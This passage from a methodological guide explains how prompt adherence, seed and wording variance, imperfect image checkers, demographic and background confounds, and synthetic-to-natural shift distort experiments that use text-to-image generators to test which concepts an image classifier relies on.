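so the experimenter sees half of the real effect. With a negated comparison prompt the loss can be far worse. If collars appeared in 95% of one set and 87% of the other, the same classifier would show a prompt effect of 0.024, which an experimenter could easily report as "the classifier ignores collars".

Dividing the prompt effect by the change in the share of images with collars gives 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, the correct answer. Economists use the same calculation, the Wald estimator, when only some of the people offered a treatment take it. It requires the exclusion restriction that also troubled the survey experiments: the words may affect the score only through the collar. From the linear formula for the prompt effect,

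prompt effect / change in collar share = concept effect + contamination / change in collar share

where the contamination is everything contributed by confounding attributes. Suppose the word "collar" also moves some dogs indoors and this adds 0.05 to the average score. The prompt effect is then 0.20, and the division gives 0.40. The correction has doubled the contamination from 0.05 to 0.10. If the collar share had changed by only 0.05, a contamination of just 0.01 would have added 0.20 to the estimate.

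The correction is therefore riskiest when adherence is poor, which is also when researchers are most tempted to use it. It makes sense to report the raw prompt effect, the two shares and the corrected figure together. If the share barely changed, better prompts will help more than the correction.

### Sensitivity to wording and to the seed

Rewriting the GenEval prompts raised Flux.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3% without any change to the model. This gain may overstate the effect of wording, because the rewritten prompts also add detail. When the images are used to explain a classifier, the added detail carries the same risk as letting a language model write the two prompts separately.

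*When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, with ten paraphrases of each description and the same ten seeds for every paraphrase. It measured how accurately an image was recovered after being run backwards through the generator and then forwards again, rather than adherence or a classifier's score. For a cat on a wooden table, the average ranged from 30.3 to 54.3 decibels depending on the paraphrase. For a squirrel on a fence and for Hokusai's *Great Wave*, every wording gave poor results. In *SoS* (2026), a study of prompts in different languages, three formulations gave nearly the same results, with scores that differed by about 0.025 on average and correlations of about 0.9. So experimenters have no standard figure to use for the effect of wording.

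The random seed also affects whether an image matches its prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of a given kind, generating 480 images with each of five seeds. A vision-language model then counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. Picking the best and worst of five exaggerates the gap a little, but the difference held up on new kinds of objects, at 38.3% against 17.5%. The seed influences where the generator places things, and some layouts leave more room for four objects than others.

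A seed's effect on the image can be strong. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that a classifier could identify the seed from the image with over 99.9% accuracy, and that some seeds consistently gave grey images or large areas of sky. Both seed studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be stronger or weaker in current models. Still, an experiment with three seeds might test only three layouts. Using the same seed for both prompts in a pair helps balance the layouts, and using many seeds keeps any one layout from dominating.

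In Gautam and colleagues' benchmark, regenerating 1,000 of the pairs with four seeds each left the overall index unchanged, but the index for a single pair varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Seed variation averages out over many prompts, but it may still affect an explanation based on one prompt.

### More paraphrases or more seeds

Suppose an experimenter writes ten paraphrases of "a photo of a dog wearing a collar" and generates 50 images from each. True average scores vary between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the scores of images from the same paraphrase vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. How precise is the overall average?

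Call the number of paraphrases P, the number of images per paraphrase n, and the two standard deviations s_between and s_within. Each paraphrase brings its own deviation, which all of its images share. Averaging over paraphrases divides the variance of these deviations by P, while averaging over images divides the remaining variance by the total number of images, P × n:

variance of the average = s_between² / P + s_within² / (P × n)

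With the numbers above, this is 0.08² / 10 + 0.25² / 500 = 0.00064 + 0.000125, and the square root gives a standard error of about 0.028. Treating all 500 images as independent would mean dividing the overall standard deviation of 0.26 by the square root of 500, which gives 0.012, less than half the true value. The 500 images estimate this average only about as precisely as 90 independent images would.

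Extra seeds reduce only the last term of the formula, while extra paraphrases reduce both.

| Paraphrases | Images per paraphrase | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.012 |

With ten paraphrases, the standard error cannot fall below 0.08 / √10, or about 0.025, however many seeds are used. For a fixed number of images, it is best to use as many paraphrases as possible. With one image per paraphrase, the images are independent, so the standard error falls to 0.012, the figure that was wrong for ten paraphrases.

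This calculation assumes that the claim is about all prompts for a dog with a collar. If the claim is only about those ten prompts, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the correct standard error is 0.25 / √500, or 0.011. The calculation also assumes that the paraphrases are a fair sample. Ten near-copies from a language model will vary less than the prompts other people would write, so the calculated error will be too small.

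The simplest correct method for a prompt effect is to write each paraphrase once with the collar and once without, then compute the difference in average score for each pair. The standard error is the standard deviation of the ten differences divided by √10. Anything about a paraphrase that raises both scores equally cancels out. Each paraphrase should have its own set of seeds, which its two versions can share. If all the paraphrases reuse the same 50 seeds, the effects of those particular seeds add a shared error that more paraphrases cannot reduce.

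### Ways of checking the images

Human judges are the usual standard, but they disagree too. In Kamath and colleagues' study of the simple GenEval prompts, all three judges agreed on 85.1% of the images. Elfatairy and colleagues used harder prompts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Individual judges reached 0.66 against the majority of the other two. It helps to define the concept in advance, for example by deciding whether a bandana counts as a collar. The judges also shouldn't see the classifier's scores.

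The main automatic option is visual question answering, in which a vision-language model receives the image and a question such as "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Another is to combine a detector, which finds and outlines objects, with rules about colour and position. CLIP similarity takes the least computation. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, trained so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The checker compares the image's list with the prompt's.

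Elfatairy and colleagues compared these options with the majority vote of three human judges on 600 images. Precision is the share of images the checker passed that people also accepted, and recall is the share of images people accepted that the checker also passed.

| Checker | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question per element | 0.74 | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question for the whole prompt | 0.48 | not given | not given |
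| Detector with rules | 0.72 | 79.2% | 85.0% |

The best question-answering model accepted about one in six wrong images and rejected slightly more than one in six good ones. Checking each image took between four and five questions on average, so a single question about a collar should produce fewer errors. The detector's figures are slightly optimistic because Elfatairy and colleagues had tuned its thresholds on 140 of the 600 images. CLIP and other similarity scores don't give yes-or-no answers, but their rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.28 at most, compared with 0.63 for the best question-answering model.

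The question's wording matters as much as the choice of model. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", agreement with people fell for all eight question-answering models, by up to 0.19. It is safer to ask whether the collar is there, and treat "no" as its absence, than to ask whether it is missing.

Gautam and colleagues' results show that CLIP scores can differ very little between positive and negated images. On average, the question-answering model's scores differed by 0.09 to 0.16, while CLIP's differed by at most 0.004.

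Checkers also go out of date. GenEval's checker, a detector combined with CLIP, was within about three percentage points of human judgment for the generators of 2022 and 2023. But it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 75.4%, compared with 93.1% from people. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling generators, treats the original GenEval as secondary evidence partly for this reason. Kamath and colleagues found that question-answering models that judged a whole prompt at once also agreed less with people on generators released after those models. Asking about each element separately reduced the decline.

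A checker can rank images well and still misestimate the share that match their prompts. Kamath and colleagues' method, Soft-TIFA, asks a model one question about each element of the prompt and averages the model's confidence. When given one correct and one incorrect image, it scored the correct one higher 94.5% of the time. But its average score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on whole prompts was 44.6%, while people's was 31.0%.

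Errors in the measured share carry over into the corrected effect. If a checker finds 90% of real collars but also reports one on 10% of bare-necked dogs, it will report 58% and 18% in the example where 60% and 10% of the images have collars. The measured change in share is then 0.40 instead of 0.50, and dividing 0.15 by it gives a corrected effect of 0.375 instead of 0.30. An experimenter who knows the error rates can correct the measured change by dividing it by 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The experimenter can estimate those rates by labelling a few hundred images by hand, in both sets, because a checker may find large red collars more easily than thin brown ones.

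### Discarding images that fail the check

Many experimenters throw away the bad images. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) needed example images for a method that represents a concept as a direction in the classifier's internal activity. For six of their concepts, including "pews", "pipes" and "brass", they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the bare word as a prompt and generated 200 images. They then removed errors and artifacts by hand. They don't describe the errors, but "pipes" could mean plumbing, organ pipes or tobacco pipes. Some of the same researchers later used a quality filter in a study of synthetic concept vectors.

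When De Santis and colleagues added 30 random images to 30 good ones, their method's result changed only slightly. The concept's direction is the average for the concept images minus the average for random images, so random additions mostly make it shorter, and the method rescales it afterwards. Random images would also shrink a prompt effect, but rescaling can't correct that, because the size of the difference is the result. Rescaling also wouldn't help if most of the "brass" images showed trumpets, since that changes the direction itself.

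Discarding pictures that lack the requested concept can also create a confound where the generator had none. The invented classifier ignores collars and gives 0.9 to dogs indoors and 0.5 to dogs outdoors. Half the dogs are indoors under both prompts, so both sets average 0.70. But the generator draws the requested collar in 90% of the indoor pictures and only 30% of the outdoor ones, where the dogs are smaller. Removing the pictures without collars from the collar set leaves it 75% indoors, with an average of 0.80, so the cleaning alone produces a prompt effect of 0.10.

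The experimenter can avoid this by keeping all the images and using the labels only to compute the shares. With edited photographs, the experimenter can instead drop each failed edit along with its original, which keeps the backgrounds balanced. The result then applies to the kind of photograph on which the edit works.

A filter is riskiest when it shares the generator's text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux.1-dev both use CLIP to encode prompts, so filtering their images by CLIP similarity compares each image with a text representation that helped to produce it. If CLIP represents "without a collar" almost like "with a collar", the generator will tend to draw a collar and the filter will tend to pass the image. And if CLIP's embedding of "collar" also partly encodes living rooms, the filter will score collared dogs on sofas higher than collared dogs in fields, making the confound worse.

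This danger follows from how the systems work, but none of these studies measured its size. The encoder is probably not the only source of error. When Elfatairy and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, though another setting also differed between the runs. A checker with the same encoder could still catch mistakes that arise later in the generator.

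Replacing CLIP with a question-answering model does not always separate the checker from the generator. For example, Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, which people also use as a checker. It is better to use a checker from another model family and review a sample of its acceptances and rejections by hand.

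## Finding what else the generator changed

Even when every requested collar is on the right dog, the two sets of images can differ in other ways. The generator may change a dog's pose or companions as well as the background, and it gives people an age, a sex and a skin tone that the prompt didn't specify. An experimenter can't prevent all of this, but can measure which properties differ between the two sets and how much of the score difference they account for.

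### What the generator fills in

The best measurements concern people, because researchers have audited generators for social bias for years. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested four descriptions that most readers would treat as interchangeable, each followed by "photorealistic". GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each generated 400 images per prompt, and DeepFace, a face analysis program, estimated the apparent sex and age of each person.

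| Prompt | GPT: women | GPT: mean age | Gemini: women | Gemini: mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 33.7 | 86.5% | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 32.9 | 89.8% | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 31.2 | 99.0% | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 29.0 | 99.5% | 28.5 |

The two generators have opposite defaults for sex, though DeepFace classified about 96% of the faces from each as white. Prompts that produce a larger share of women also produce a lower average age in GPT's images and a higher one in Gemini's. An experimenter therefore can't assume that one generator behaves like another.

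Suppose a classifier gives women a score 0.10 higher than men, and an experimenter writes "someone wearing glasses" in one prompt and "a human being" in the other. If the shares in the table hold for these prompts, changing the noun alone adds about 0.07 to the prompt effect with GPT-Image-1.5 and about 0.01 with Gemini.

Prompts that name a job produce similar defaults. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) covers 12 occupations, with ten images per occupation from each generator. Doctors and athletes were mostly men, nurses and models were mostly women, and light skin dominated in most occupations. Ten images are too few to estimate shares precisely, but the pattern agrees with larger audits.

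### How one word moves several attributes

In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) replaced the words in a prompt one at a time to find which one was responsible for a skew. Deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical prompt, so they used BERT to suggest substitutes. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to label the sex of the person.

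Women made up 16% of the people in images generated from the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital". Replacing "doctor" with other words raised the share to 53%, replacing "respected" raised it to 27%, and replacing "hospital" reduced it to zero. An experimenter who swaps hospitals for other buildings to test whether a classifier uses the setting would therefore also change the share of doctors who are women.

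Changing one word at a time can miss a link between a prompt's wording and the gender of the people drawn. When Lin and colleagues replaced any single word in "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", the generator still drew only men, because the remaining words were enough to keep the people male. As a result, no word appeared to have any influence. When they replaced two words at once, women appeared, and "ceo" and "company" turned out to matter most.

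*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general search for such links. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists attributes that the generator might skew for a given prompt. For each attribute, it writes counterfactual prompts, which are copies of the original with that attribute set to a particular value. The generator draws 48 images for each prompt, and a vision-language model answers the same questions about all of them. The method then compares how often each answer occurs for the original prompt and for each counterfactual.

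The program compares the two sets of images using a similarity score. It takes the smaller and larger of the two counts for each answer, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. In the collar example, with 100 images from each prompt, the first prompt gives 40 indoor and 60 outdoor scenes, and the second gives 80 indoor and 20 outdoor. The similarity for the background alone is (40 + 20) / (80 + 60) = 0.43, where identical sets would score 1. The score is useful for ranking attributes, but the counts are more informative for someone explaining a classifier because they show what changed.

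With this method, Chinchure and colleagues found that the ratio of men to women among generated pharmacists rose when Asia or Africa was added to the prompt and fell when Europe was added. They also looked for what they call incidental correlations, such as glasses on computer programmers. These have received less attention than social stereotypes, but they matter just as much here. If a classifier responds to glasses, glasses are a confounding attribute in any comparison that involves programmers.

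The most recent large audit shows the same thing for attractiveness, an attribute few people would think to list. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. Networks trained on human ratings then predicted how attractive people would find each face.

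In all 27 generators, faces from prompts containing "White" scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts containing "Black", by an average of 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations. The scoring networks may themselves be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people, where the gaps were only 0.23 and 0.38. Bias in the networks therefore can't account for the whole difference, and the generators also changed how flattering the picture was when the demographic word changed.

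### Predicting the changes from captions

Captioned photographs are a good guide to the generator's biases only if the captions resemble the prompt. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, which examines whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data.

They chose 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For comparison, they sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. They defined amplification as

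|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in training images are women and only 10% of the generated ones are, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, so the generator seemed to make the imbalance much worse.

Most of the measured amplification came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. The prompts never mentioned sex, but 59.5% of the captions did, and captions mention it more often when it is unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, the caption specified sex for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Captions that mention sex therefore added images of women to the training sample that a neutral prompt would not be expected to produce. Excluding those captions reduced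 the average amplification to 8.66 points. Choosing only captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When Seshadri and colleagues used the captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

Searching photo captions for the word "collar" has the same problem. People may mention a collar mainly when it is new or unusual, or when they are selling one. The results could include many product photographs on white backgrounds, which a prompt for a dog wearing a collar might rarely produce. It is better to choose captions that read like the prompt and use them to list attributes to check in the generated images.

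Prompts that are close in meaning can still produce images of different groups of people. In the same study, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The two prompts in a comparison should therefore share sentence structure as well as subject.

### Auditing the two image sets

An audit of the images has four steps:

1. List the attributes that might differ, using captions, a language model, and a look through some of the images. It is best to do this before seeing the classifier's scores, so that the scores don't influence which attributes make the list.
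2. Label every image in both sets for each attribute, without telling the labellers which prompt produced it.
3. Compare the shares. An attribute with the same share in both sets contributes nothing to the sum in the linear formula.
4. For each attribute whose share differs, compare the classifier's scores among images that have the same value of it.

The last step is called stratification, and each group of images with the same value is a stratum. The example below applies stratification to the invented classifier that ignores collars, with 100 images per prompt.

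| Background | Collar prompt | Plain prompt | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 80 images, average 0.90 | 40 images, average 0.90 | 0 |
| Outdoors | 20 images, average 0.50 | 60 images, average 0.50 | 0 |
| All images | average 0.82 | average 0.66 | 0.16 |

The gap of 0.16 disappears within each background.

Stratification also recovers the effect that the generator masked in the second invented example, where a collar adds 0.16 but both overall averages were 0.62. The averages with and without collars are 0.86 and 0.70 indoors, and 0.46 and 0.30 outdoors, a difference of 0.16 in both strata.

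If the difference varies between strata, the experimenter has to choose how to weight them when combining them. In the earlier interaction example, weighting the strata by the backgrounds from the plain prompt gives an overall difference of 0.12, and weighting them by those from the collar prompt gives 0.04. Reporting the two strata separately avoids this choice and gives the reader more information.

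Balance also affects precision. If scores vary within each background with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the experimenter weights the two backgrounds equally, the 200 images in the table give a standard error of 0.040. If half of each set had been indoors, the standard error would have been 0.035. The difference is small, but it grows quickly as the number of images in any one cell approaches zero.

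Stratification becomes impractical when many attributes differ. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 strata, most of which would be empty. Regression handles more attributes by fitting the same linear model as before to the individual images:

score = a + b × collar + g₁ × indoors + g₂ × person present + … + error

A computer finds the coefficients that best fit the images, and b, the collar's coefficient, estimates the collar's effect with the listed attributes held fixed. This assumes that the collar's effect doesn't depend on those attributes. The experimenter can test the assumption for an important attribute by adding a term for the combination, such as collar × indoors. If that term's coefficient is clearly different from zero, a single value of b is misleading.

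The variable "collar" can stand for either the prompt or the label for whether a collar is visible. Using the label reduces the dilution from missing collars, but it can add a confound, as can discarding the images without collars. If collars are easier to see in close-ups, the distance to the dog has to be on the list too.

### Half a million human ratings

Balakrishnan and colleagues adjusted their face generator to separate hair length from masculinity, then had people label its images to check for remaining links.

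Their generator produced 1,000 sets of eight related faces, with each set covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each image for each of eight properties, including age, make-up, facial hair and how fake it looked. Including ratings of 5,000 images used to set up the generator's controls, they collected about 520,000 ratings in roughly ten hours. At 1.2 cents per rating, the raters' pay comes to about $6,200.

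Balakrishnan and colleagues used the human ratings in place of the generator's settings. If the settings specified a woman and the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man's. The researchers removed faces that looked fake, faces of children and teenagers, and faces whose sex, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,335 images. They ran their regression on the errors two gender classifiers made on these images.

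On photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as earlier research had found for commercial systems. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible coefficient in the regression, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and sex all had clear effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair explains the difference. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would make more of its errors on dark-skinned women.

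This explanation is plausible, but the two image sets differed in source as well as balance, since one was generated and the other was photographic. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The regression did not include earrings, so if they help the classifiers recognise women, they could have hidden part of a real disadvantage for darker skin.

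The ratings did help separate the effects of hair length and facial hair. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. The classifiers made no more errors on long-haired men than on short-haired ones, and Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the beards offset the effect of longer hair. Comparing error rates by hair length alone would have suggested that hair length doesn't matter for men. Because raters had also recorded facial hair, the regression could estimate a separate coefficient for each attribute.

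Their results show that the difference in errors between the sexes changes with age, so an average over ages depends on how many people of each age the images show. They therefore overstate their case when they claim that effects measured this way describe the classifier, not the test images, and so hold for any population.

The approach doesn't always eliminate demographic differences. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied it to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person, and had human observers judge how similar the synthetic faces looked. The three models they tested were less accurate for Black and East Asian groups.

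### When adjustment fails

Adjustment requires images of every combination being compared. In Balestrio's audit, Gemini generated men in only two of 400 images (0.5%) for the prompt "someone". An experimenter would need about 10,000 images from that prompt to collect 50 of men. If a collar prompt produced only indoor scenes, there would be no images of collared dogs outdoors to compare. For the classifier that responds to collars only outdoors, the indoor comparison would show no effect, and no analysis of those images could reveal the outdoor effect.

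A regression will still return an estimate when a cell is empty, but that estimate depends on the assumption that the collar has the same effect outdoors as indoors. The experimenter should therefore count the images in each cell before fitting the regression. If a cell is nearly empty, the experimenter can fix this by prompting for the missing combination ("a dog wearing a collar in a field") and checking that the generated images show it.

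Wrong labels are harder to notice, and even a low error rate can do considerable damage. Suppose software mislabels the background in 10% of the images from each prompt. The stratum labelled "indoors" then contains some outdoor scenes, and more of them in the plain set, which has more outdoor scenes to mislabel. Repeating the calculation for the classifier that ignores collars gives a difference of 0.05 among images labelled "indoors" and 0.10 among those labelled "outdoors". The average is about 0.07, so the adjustment leaves nearly half of the false effect of 0.16.

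Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their vision-language model answered 18% of questions wrongly. In a simulation, errors at that rate changed their similarity scores by only 4.73%, because comparing whole sets of images is not very sensitive to individual errors. Adjusting the classifier's scores is more sensitive to them. If 18% of the backgrounds were mislabelled, about 0.11 of the false 0.16 would remain after the adjustment.

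The labels for the most important attributes are therefore worth checking on a good number of images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared DeepFace's labels for sex with one author's judgment on 50 generated images and found agreement on 48. With a sample of only 50, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

Some images have no correct label. In *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Masrourisaadat, Sedaghatkish and colleagues, 2024), people judged images from models available in 2023 and marked the person's sex as "uncertain" in 30% of Stable Diffusion's images and 80% of Dall-E Mini's. Recent generators draw much clearer faces, but other attributes can still be ambiguous, as when a dog stands in a doorway, neither indoors nor outdoors. It is better to keep such images as a separate category than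 to drop them, since dropping them can unbalance the sets.

An error in one label can also depend on another attribute. Balestrio measured skin tone from the colour of the facial skin, and the prompts for which Gemini drew the most women also gave the darkest measured tones. But the generators often drew women with blush on their cheeks, which was partly measured as darker skin. Adjusting for skin tone in these images would partly adjust for make-up, and so for sex.

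The labels also need to come from a model unrelated to the target classifier. Alvero and colleagues tested whether visible properties explained the gap in predicted attractiveness between faces from "White" and "Black" prompts. Their regression controlled for age, skin lightness, facial fat and image blur, and then for 38 more attributes such as hair and make-up. On their two main measures, 77% and 99% of the gap remained. On a third measure, the gap fell from 0.167 to 0.000. The attractiveness score for that measure came from the same network as the 38 attributes, so Alvero and colleagues warn that the attributes may have absorbed the score. An experimenter who labels backgrounds with a model related to the target classifier could likewise remove a real effect by adjusting for those labels.

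The hardest problem is an attribute that nobody listed. On the two main measures, most of the gap remained after 42 adjustments. The remaining gap might reflect a direct response to the features that the demographic word produced, or some other change in the faces that the adjustments missed. Alvero and colleagues don't treat it as a causal effect, and someone explaining a classifier should be equally careful with whatever gap is left after adjustment.

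A language model can help write the list but can't complete it. Chinchure and colleagues asked people which attributes were relevant to 100 prompts. The participants agreed with 90% of the attributes GPT-3.5 had proposed, but GPT-3.5 had proposed only 54% of the attributes they considered relevant. It had proposed 87% of the relevant common social attributes, such as sex and age, so most of what it missed was of other kinds. A current language model may well do better. It is also useful to show people unlabelled images from both sets and ask them to describe any difference, because this doesn't depend on a list.

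An unlisted attribute can bias the comparison even when it is equally common in both sets. Suppose close-ups raise the score and are usually indoors. The plain prompt produces few indoor scenes, most of them close-ups, while the collar prompt puts nearly everything indoors, including the wider shots. Among indoor images, the plain set then has a higher share of close-ups, so stratifying by background makes collars appear to lower the score.

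The linear formula at least shows how large an effect an overlooked attribute would need to have. To explain a remaining gap of 0.16, an attribute whose share differs by 20 percentage points would have to change the score by 0.8. If the listed attributes all change it by 0.1 or less, an overlooked attribute with such a strong effect is unlikely, though several weaker ones could together explain the gap.

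### Whether better generators will solve the problem

Some of these confounds will disappear as generators produce more realistic images. A better generator leaves out fewer collars and is less likely to produce a link that isn't in its training data. But much of the confounding comes from links that do exist in the data, and a generator that learns the data better will reproduce them more faithfully.

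A perfect generator's images for any caption would be indistinguishable from photographs with that caption, in the same proportions. The average score of its images for "a photo of a dog wearing a collar" would therefore equal the average over real photographs with that caption. The prompt effect would be the same as the difference found by sorting captioned photographs into two piles and comparing their average scores, which is an observational study. If 80% of the photographs in one pile were taken indoors and 40% in the other, the false effect of 0.16 would remain.

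Some evidence suggests that generators can come close to this. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the ratio of men to women in its training images almost exactly, even for very unbalanced occupations. That model dates from 2022 and its images are crude by today's standards, but it had already learned the correlation between occupation and sex well.

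A generator that matched real-world demographics would not remove the confound either. *BAFIS* (2026) compares several generators with German employment statistics and, unlike earlier comparisons with American figures, finds no increase in gender bias. This is good news for fairness but changes little for someone explaining a classifier. In the American workforce figures that Gupta and Brown used, 87% of nurses and 4% of mechanics are women, so a generator that matched them perfectly would raise the share of women in its images by 83 percentage points whenever the experimenter replaced "mechanic" with "nurse".

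Gender balance has not improved steadily across versions of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown generated 2,000 images with each of four versions, using 20 occupations and five neutral wordings. Men made up 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium. The share also varied more between wordings in the later versions, with the average standard deviation rising from 9.6 to 13.3 points. But each wording of an occupation had only 20 images, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 11 points when the true share is near half. Chance variation is largest near half, so part of the rise may reflect SD 3 Medium's more balanced output. All four models are older than the current commercial ones.

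Alvero and colleagues' audit covers newer systems and suggests caution about apparent improvements. By its automated measures, the gap in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in Midjourney version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. When people rated the faces on a seven-point scale, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. An experimenter who relied on the automated measures would have concluded that attractiveness was becoming less of a confound, even though people saw a larger difference.

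Isolating a concept requires control over the other attributes, which sometimes means making their proportions less realistic. If a generator drew equal numbers of men and women for every occupation, its images would misrepresent the workforce, but sex would no longer be confounded with occupation. Chinchure and colleagues combined their method with ITI-GEN, a technique that learns from example images how to balance an attribute. It reduced the skew towards one sex for most of the 11 occupations they tested.

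Better prompt adherence helps for the same reason. If a generator reliably follows "in a living room" and "in a park", the experimenter can use both settings equally often in the prompts with and without a collar, so that the background no longer differs between the sets. But this works only for attributes the experimenter thinks to specify, and the generator will still fill in the others.

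## Measuring the shift from photographs to generated images

Balancing the backgrounds makes two sets of generated images more like each other, but not more like photographs. Generated dogs tend to sit in the middle of the frame in good light, with or without a collar, and a classifier trained on ordinary snapshots may score them differently from dogs in photographs. This synthetic-to-natural shift can hide a real effect, or create a false one if it is stronger under one prompt than the other. Experimenters can check for it by comparing the classifier's scores on generated images with its scores on photographs of the same classes.

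### How generated images differ

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with 13 openly available models released between 2022 and 2025. In their samples, newer models tended to show the object clearly and in the centre, often in front of a blurred or plain background. Some models, including SDXL, drifted towards an art-like style when the prompt didn't specify a style. These observations come from looking at the images, not from counts.

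For each model, they also trained a new classifier on images generated with only the class name as the prompt, and tested it on photographs and on new images from the same model.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
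| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The Qwen-Image classifier had learned to classify Qwen-Image's pictures, but this hardly helped it with photographs. One reason is the low variety of the generated images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety by coverage, the share of photographs with at least one generated image close to them in CLIP's representation. Generators with low coverage generally produced worse training data.

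When the generated images lack variety, the experiment tests the concept in only a few kinds of scene. If collars affect the classifier only when the dog is far away or half hidden, an experiment whose images always show the dog close up and in full view will miss the effect, and more seeds won't help much. More detailed prompts do help. Coverage rose considerably when Adamkiewicz and colleagues used captions written from real photographs. Both prompts in the comparison then need the same added detail.

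Fast generators can make the problem worse. Distilled generators are trained to finish an image in a few steps, which makes them tempting for experiments that need thousands of images. In the same tests, accuracy on photographs was 30.5% after training on SDXL's images and 10.3% after training on images from its distilled version, SDXL-Turbo. *Fast and Useful* (2026) tested a newer distilled model, Z-Image-Turbo. A classifier trained on its images of 100 ImageNet classes got 14.0% of photographs right, compared with 77.1% after training on photographs.

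Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep the shapes in a picture and remove its texture, and others on patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which contain little except texture. The disadvantage of generated training images was much smaller with depth maps. Using detailed captions as prompts improved the results for shape but barely changed those for texture. Similarly, generators reproduced low frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness across a picture, fairly well, but they were much less faithful to high frequencies, the rapid changes from pixel to pixel that make up fine detail.

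Each generator's images also have recognisable visual traits. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four recent open models the same prompts and trained a network to tell which model had generated each image. It identified the correct model for all 3,200 test images. People choosing between only two models were right 62.61% of the time. A small network given only 38 texture measurements reached 99.76% accuracy, and a similar one reached 98.33% on images from four commercial services, including GPT-Image-2.5.

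Of the four generators, Qwen-Image produced the largest objects, and HunyuanImage-3.0's scenes looked as if they were shot through a wider lens. Captions of FLUX.2's backgrounds tended to mention warmth, while captions of Qwen-Image's mentioned darkness and greenery. Two models that both matched photographs exactly would be indistinguishable, so at most one of the four does. But a difference that a specially trained network can detect may not affect the target classifier, so the tests below use the target classifier's scores.

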